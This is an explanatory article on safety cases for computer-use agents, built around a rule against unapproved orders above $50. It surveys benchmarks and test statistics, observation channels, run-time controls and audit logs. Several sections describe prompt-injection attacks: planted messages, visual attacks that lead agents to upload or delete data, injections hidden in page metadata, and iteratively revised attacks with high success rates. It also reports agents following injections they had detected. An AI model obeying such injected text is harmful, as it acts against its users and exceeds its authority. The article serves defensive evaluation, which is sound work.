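A company that lets an agent order office supplies may want to claim that the agent almost never places an order above $50 without approval. Nobody can test every shop and every page in advance, so the claim needs an argument that connects test results to later use. Engineers call a documented argument of this kind a safety case. For a computer-use agent, it usually has four premises:

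1. The agent stayed within its limits in a controlled environment.
2. The deployment resembles that environment in what the agent observes, what it has authority to do, and who tries to mislead it.
3. The agent's constraints hold at run time.
4. The company retests the agent when something relevant changes.

What each premise requires depends on the observation channel.

| Premise | Screenshot-only | Structured state | Hybrid |
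|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed within limits in tests | Tester needs evidence beyond the screen | Tester needs evidence beyond the tree | Tests must cover every channel |
| Deployment resembles the tests | Similar screen size, layout and image history | Live software exposes the same names and identifiers | The agent also uses each channel about as often |
| Constraints hold | Few rules can refer to content | Rules can refer to elements and amounts | Every route has to pass the same check |
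| Changes trigger retesting | Redesigns are visible | Names can change while the screen looks the same | The agent may also switch channels without an error |

### Resets, planted attacks and checkers

A controlled environment lets a tester repeat a situation that would be rare or dangerous on a live site. Liao and colleagues restore their virtual machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its full state, so a file that the agent deleted in one run is there again in the next. Their scripts write the attacker's message directly into the database of a copied website, so every agent gets the same message in the same place.

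*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also uses virtual machines. Of its 492 risky tasks, 254 involve threats such as phishing sites and 238 involve risky requests from the user. The benchmark can start a threat partway through a task, for instance by opening a pop-up. Resetting the virtual machine restores the same starting conditions, but the researchers found that the same task didn't always lead to the same risky behaviour, because the model can choose differently each time.

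Agents also have to reach an attack before they can resist it. In preliminary tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the planted message. In their main tests, scripted actions therefore take the agent to that page first. The resulting attack success rate is one factor in the risk during deployment:

P(harm) = P(agent meets an attack) × P(harm | agent meets an attack)

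The other factor depends on where the agent goes. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The search missed unfamiliar wording, so the true share is higher. The average across the web is also a poor guide for an agent whose task takes it to the kind of review an attacker would target.

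To decide whether the agent broke a rule, many controlled environments use a final-state checker. This is a program that inspects the software's records after the run. For the $50 rule, it could run a query like this on the shop's database:

```
orders where total > 50 and approval is missing
```

Any result from the query is a violation, even if the screen showed an error message or the agent reported that it had ordered nothing. The query doesn't depend on the agent's observation channel, so a tester can use it to compare channels.

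*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) applies such checks to 135 administrative tasks in simulated hospital and insurance systems, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment. The tasks contain 1,698 checks, and an agent must pass all of a task's checks to complete it. Code performs 1,177 of them by querying the systems' state, and a language model judges the other 521, which concern free text such as the reasons given in an appeal. A validation on 60 of these 521 found 93.3% agreement, so some of the model's verdicts are probably wrong.

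A final-state checker misses harm that leaves no trace in the records it reads. An agent might open a patient's file without needing it, or change a delivery address and then change it back. RiOSWorld's checkers therefore run at each step and look for events such as a click in a risky area, a visit to a phishing address or a forwarded phishing email. Some benchmarks measure only the action the model chooses, not its effect. For web, desktop and mobile tasks, *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model's predicted click falls inside the malicious element.

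### Attempted and completed harm

An agent can pursue an attacker's goal and fail to reach it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran an undefended browser agent on VPI-Bench, an existing set of visual attacks. A judge found attempts in 98.8% of runs, but the agent completed the attacker's task in 35.1%. It completed 59 of 63 attacks that called for an upload, none of 54 that called for an upload and a deletion, and one of 54 that called for an upload and an edit. A safety argument can't rest on the assumption that every incomplete attack is harmless, because an upload may leak data even if the agent never carries out the deletion.

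Attempt rates can also overstate the danger. Across ten models, Yang and colleagues report risky intentions in 84.9% of runs and completed risks in 59.6%. A language model judged the intentions, and it was instructed to count clicking the "X" to close a pop-up as risky. Agents often tried this, and sometimes missed the "X" and clicked the pop-up itself, so the intention score for pop-ups includes agents that were trying to close them.

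An agent may complete few attacks because it lacks skill, as was partly true of the weaker agents that Liao and colleagues tested. A company that relies on a low completion rate should therefore repeat the attack tests with every new model, even one that does better on ordinary tasks.

### Identifiers that real portals rarely have

HealthAdminBench offers two ways to observe its simulated systems. Agents can work from screenshots or from a version of the accessibility tree in which each usable element has a `data-testid`. Developers add these fixed identifiers to web pages so that automated tests can find the elements. With an invented identifier, an agent could enter an insurance number like this:

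```
fill(member-id, "4471")
```

An identifier like this is unique, describes the field's purpose, and can stay the same when the visible label changes. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that real health-record and insurance systems typically don't expose such identifiers. On a live portal, the same field might have no name, so an agent that always filled in the right field during the test could choose the wrong one there. A safety rule that holds back every click on `submit-authorization` would likewise never trigger on a site that doesn't use that identifier.

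Agents generally completed more tasks with the cleaner tree than with screenshots, especially when their prompts also explained how to use the portals. The main results come from tests with screenshots, which live systems can supply. The best agent in those tests, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's computer-use tool, completed 36.3% of the tasks.

However, the researchers used only the tree when they trained a model for this work, to save money. After training on 100 tasks, Qwen 3.5 completed 40% of the remaining 35, which was 23 percentage points more than before training and over 14 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. With only 35 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 56%. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with screenshots or on a portal without the identifiers.

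The simulated systems also lack the CAPTCHAs, multi-factor logins and session timeouts of live ones, and their interfaces never change. Some tasks test a safety limit directly by requiring the agent to stop when a document is missing or invalid. Passing such a task with clean records is weaker evidence that the agent would stop when it should in a hospital where the same information might be in a badly scanned fax.

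The loss from switching to screenshots also depends on how difficult the interface is. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested six models on individual interface components. On the easiest level, they passed 87.7% of the tests with an accessibility tree and 83.0% with screenshots. On the hardest level, they passed 71.4% and 49.5%. A company that compared the two channels only on simple forms would find a gap of about five points and could miss a 22-point gap on harder interfaces. These figures measure task success rather than harm, so they can't be used to estimate the risk of unauthorized orders.

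### Why RiOSWorld uses screenshots

RiOSWorld supports accessibility trees and numbered marks, but its main tests use screenshots alone. Preliminary tests suggested that agents could do the tasks that way, and it saved tokens and time. Yang and colleagues also tried numbered marks and a combination of screenshots and trees. They report no substantial difference in how often risks occurred, but give no figures.

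Screenshots make a test's observations easier to reproduce in deployment, since nearly every application can supply them. But two screenshot-only agents can still receive different information if one is given more past screenshots than the other. RiOSWorld gives the model only the current screenshot, because models with a longer history sometimes tried to act on things they had seen on earlier screens. Many deployed harnesses keep several screenshots, so their agents could make the errors that RiOSWorld's set-up was designed to avoid.

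The benchmark's rates also can't be used to estimate how often an agent would behave riskily in everyday office work. Its designers removed tasks that rarely led to risky behaviour and made some of the remaining risks easier to trigger, which is a good way to find weaknesses.

Other benchmarks use different channels. Korgul and colleagues gave their agents only accessibility trees in their main tests, also partly to save money. Trees let them test more models and ensured that the planted text reached every agent exactly as written. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests data-science work on a desktop, combines screenshots and trees in its main experiments because the combination improves grounding. These are practical reasons, so a deployer still has to check whether a benchmark's channel matches its own agent's.

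### The missing comparison

A direct comparison would give screenshot-only, tree-only and hybrid versions of the same agent the same opportunities to do harm, and score them all with the same final-state checker. No 2026 benchmark appears to have done this. Korgul and colleagues made part of this comparison in 2025, testing trees with and without screenshots on a copy of Google Calendar.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more channels, but its comparison across them measures only how well models detect injections, not what agents do. It provides 38,675 pairs of web pages, one with an injection and one without, as HTML, Markdown (simplified text), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. Detection scores in one format don't reliably predict scores in another. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are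 correct, was 78.4 with trees and 37.5 with screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell only from 83.2 to 78.7.

Models also sometimes followed injections that they could detect. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it had flagged the same page as an attack in a separate test. A deployer therefore can't substitute a detection score for a test of the agent's actions.

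The researchers kept only injections that appear in all four formats. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out attacks that reach only some channels. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70% of the injections in their collection were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. An agent that reads raw HTML may receive this text, but a screenshot-only agent won't. A benchmark for a particular deployment needs both the shared attacks and those specific to the agent's channel.

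### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the company's agent completes 300 independent test tasks without a single unauthorized order. If the true failure rate per task were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 clean runs would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The true rate may be well below 1%, but for a company with 1,000 orders a week, the result is still compatible with about ten unauthorized orders a week. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

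The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test tasks are a random sample of the deployed work. If a tester reaches 300 runs by running ten tasks thirty times each, and each task either always causes a failure or never does, the repeats add no information. The tester then has only ten observations, and the bound is about 26%. The bound is also invalid if developers repeatedly adjust the agent and rerun the same 300 tasks until none fails, because the agent may then be fitted to those tasks.

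*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on training capable and safe agents, measures safety on the 300 tasks in OS-BLIND. The agents receive only screenshots and have at most 20 turns per task. A perfect score would support the 1% bound only for a deployment with similar tasks and a similar set-up.

Now suppose the company tested its agent only on sites with a usable accessibility tree, but 20% of its deployed tasks fall back to screenshots. The tests say nothing about those tasks, so in the worst case all of them fail:

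0.8 × 0.0099 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.21

The bound for all tasks together is about 21%. The true rate is probably far lower, but the company has no test evidence to show this. Just 60 clean runs on the screenshot fallback would lower the combined bound to about 2.2%. This calculation uses 97.5% confidence for each channel to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

Blocking the fallback also works, but the agent then leaves a fifth of the tasks undone, and the 1% bound applies only to the tasks it attempts.

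### Attackers who revise their text

Attackers look for messages that work, so a failure rate measured on a fixed set of attacks can be far too low. *BrowseSafe++* includes a test in which a program runs an attack, examines why it failed and rewrites it, up to 64 times per task. The table shows success rates for two of the seven agents over 1,024 tasks.

| Agent | Original injection | After revision | After revision, attacks that must change data or settings |
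|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |

The last column covers only the tasks with such a goal, while the other goals needed only a false or altered answer. The last column is more relevant for an agent that places orders.

The attacker in this test gets feedback from the agent after each attempt and can reset the environment. Someone posting reviews on a real online shop would usually learn less and might lose the account after a few tries, but attackers could practise on their own copy of a widely sold agent. A claim that an agent resists attacks should therefore include how many attempts the attacker had, what feedback they received, and which channels they could write to.

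### Testing the constraint itself

An agent can pass 300 runs without ever trying to place an order above $50, and those runs don't test whether the spending check works. To test the check, the company has to send it forbidden actions directly. For example, the company could try to submit a $60 order by clicking the button, by pressing Enter and by running a script, then try again on a page where the shop has renamed the button.

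For structured state, the tests can be ordinary software tests with known right answers. In a screenshot-only deployment, the check can misread the total, so the company must measure the check's error rate separately. A hybrid deployment needs the same tests for every route the agent can use to act, including its fallback.

In their survey of computer-use agents, Chen and colleagues rank run-time controls from weakest to strongest: logging alone, verification after each action, a preview of the plan, confirmation of individual steps, and approval of high-impact actions. They argue that the choice of control should depend on how much damage an action can do, not only on how difficult the task is. If the safety argument relies on human approval, the tests also need people who review as many requests as they would at work, because how carefully a tester reads five requests isn't good evidence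 of how an employee will handle 200.

### When channels differ or change

An agent may observe software through one channel in training, another in testing and a third in deployment. Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained on rich DOM data can do well on benchmarks and then fail when it has to work from screenshots or a remote desktop. A model trained on screenshots may ignore structure that would have made it more precise.

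For a safety argument, the most serious mismatch is between testing and deployment. If a company trains a model on trees and deploys it on screenshots, the agent may perform badly. Testing on screenshots will show this, but if the company tests on trees, the results look good and the problem appears only in use.

Channels can also start to differ after release. Chen and colleagues distinguish changes to the model, the software it operates, and the surrounding plugins and tools. They recommend fixing version numbers, reviewing extensions and requiring a new evaluation before an update goes live. Their survey doesn't measure how quickly test results become outdated.

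A company can often delay an update to its own agent, but it can't stop an online shop from redesigning its checkout page. Someone supervising a screenshot-only agent may notice the new design, but a change to the accessibility tree may be invisible, such as when a developer removes the label from a button that still shows the same icon. Bedi and colleagues note that frequent interface updates could make agents that depend on stable identifiers less reliable.

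In a hybrid deployment, a damaged tree may cause no error. The agent finds fewer usable elements and uses screenshots more often, so every task may still succeed while more of the work moves to a less-tested channel. The harness can detect this shift by recording which channel each action used. In the earlier example, the company could keep its worst-case bound below 2% only if untested screenshot tasks stayed below about 1% of the total. It could set an automatic limit at that level and retest or block the screenshot fallback when the agent exceeds it.

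### What an auditor can reconstruct

An auditor investigating an unauthorized order has to work from whatever the harness recorded. The auditor can learn different things from screenshots with click coordinates than from a log of structured events.

| Auditor's question | Screenshots and coordinates | Structured events |
|---|---|---|
| What could a person at the display see? | The screen at each capture | Little about layout, colour or overlapping windows |
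| Which control did the agent use? | An inference from the position | The element's name and reference |
| Was there an instruction in a hidden label? | No evidence | Present if the harness saved the full tree |
| Which of 10,000 runs included an order above $50? | Needs text recognition on every image | A database query, if the log includes totals |
| Did the shop accept the order? | Only what the page displayed | Only what the page or the shop's reply reported |

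The shop's order records are the most reliable way to answer the last question, but a company whose agent buys from shops it doesn't run may have only a confirmation email or a card statement.

Chen and colleagues note that clicks and keystrokes are hard to replay meaningfully. If an auditor repeats a click at the same coordinates after a redesign, the click may land on a different button. Commands and API calls are easier to replay, though their effects can be harder to undo. An auditor should replay either kind only in a copy of the system, since repeating an order in a live shop could mean buying the goods twice.

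Structured logs also repeat any errors in the structured state. If the tree listed a total of $48 while the page displayed $148, a log of the tree alone would make the order look permitted. A screenshot from the same moment would show the discrepancy. Keeping both gives the auditor more evidence but means storing more private information.

A screenshot captures everything in view, whether or not the task needs it. In a hospital, a screenshot of one patient's referral might also show a list of other patients or a colleague's message. Chen and colleagues name incidental screen content, passwords, session tokens and data sent to outside tools among the main privacy risks. If the model runs on another company's servers, the screenshots leave the hospital before anyone decides whether to log them.

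Structured events can be much more selective than screenshots. For many audits, the log could contain only the referral number, the form's name, the action and the result. But a full accessibility tree may include patients further down the list whom the screenshot doesn't show, and recording every keystroke could store a password that the screen showed only as dots.

One compromise is to keep selected events for a long time and delete full screenshots and trees after a short period unless someone reports a problem. The company then has to discover an incident before the deletion date to keep its full record. It could instead mask private details and keep the images longer, but a program has to find those details first, and the mask might cover the text that misled the agent.
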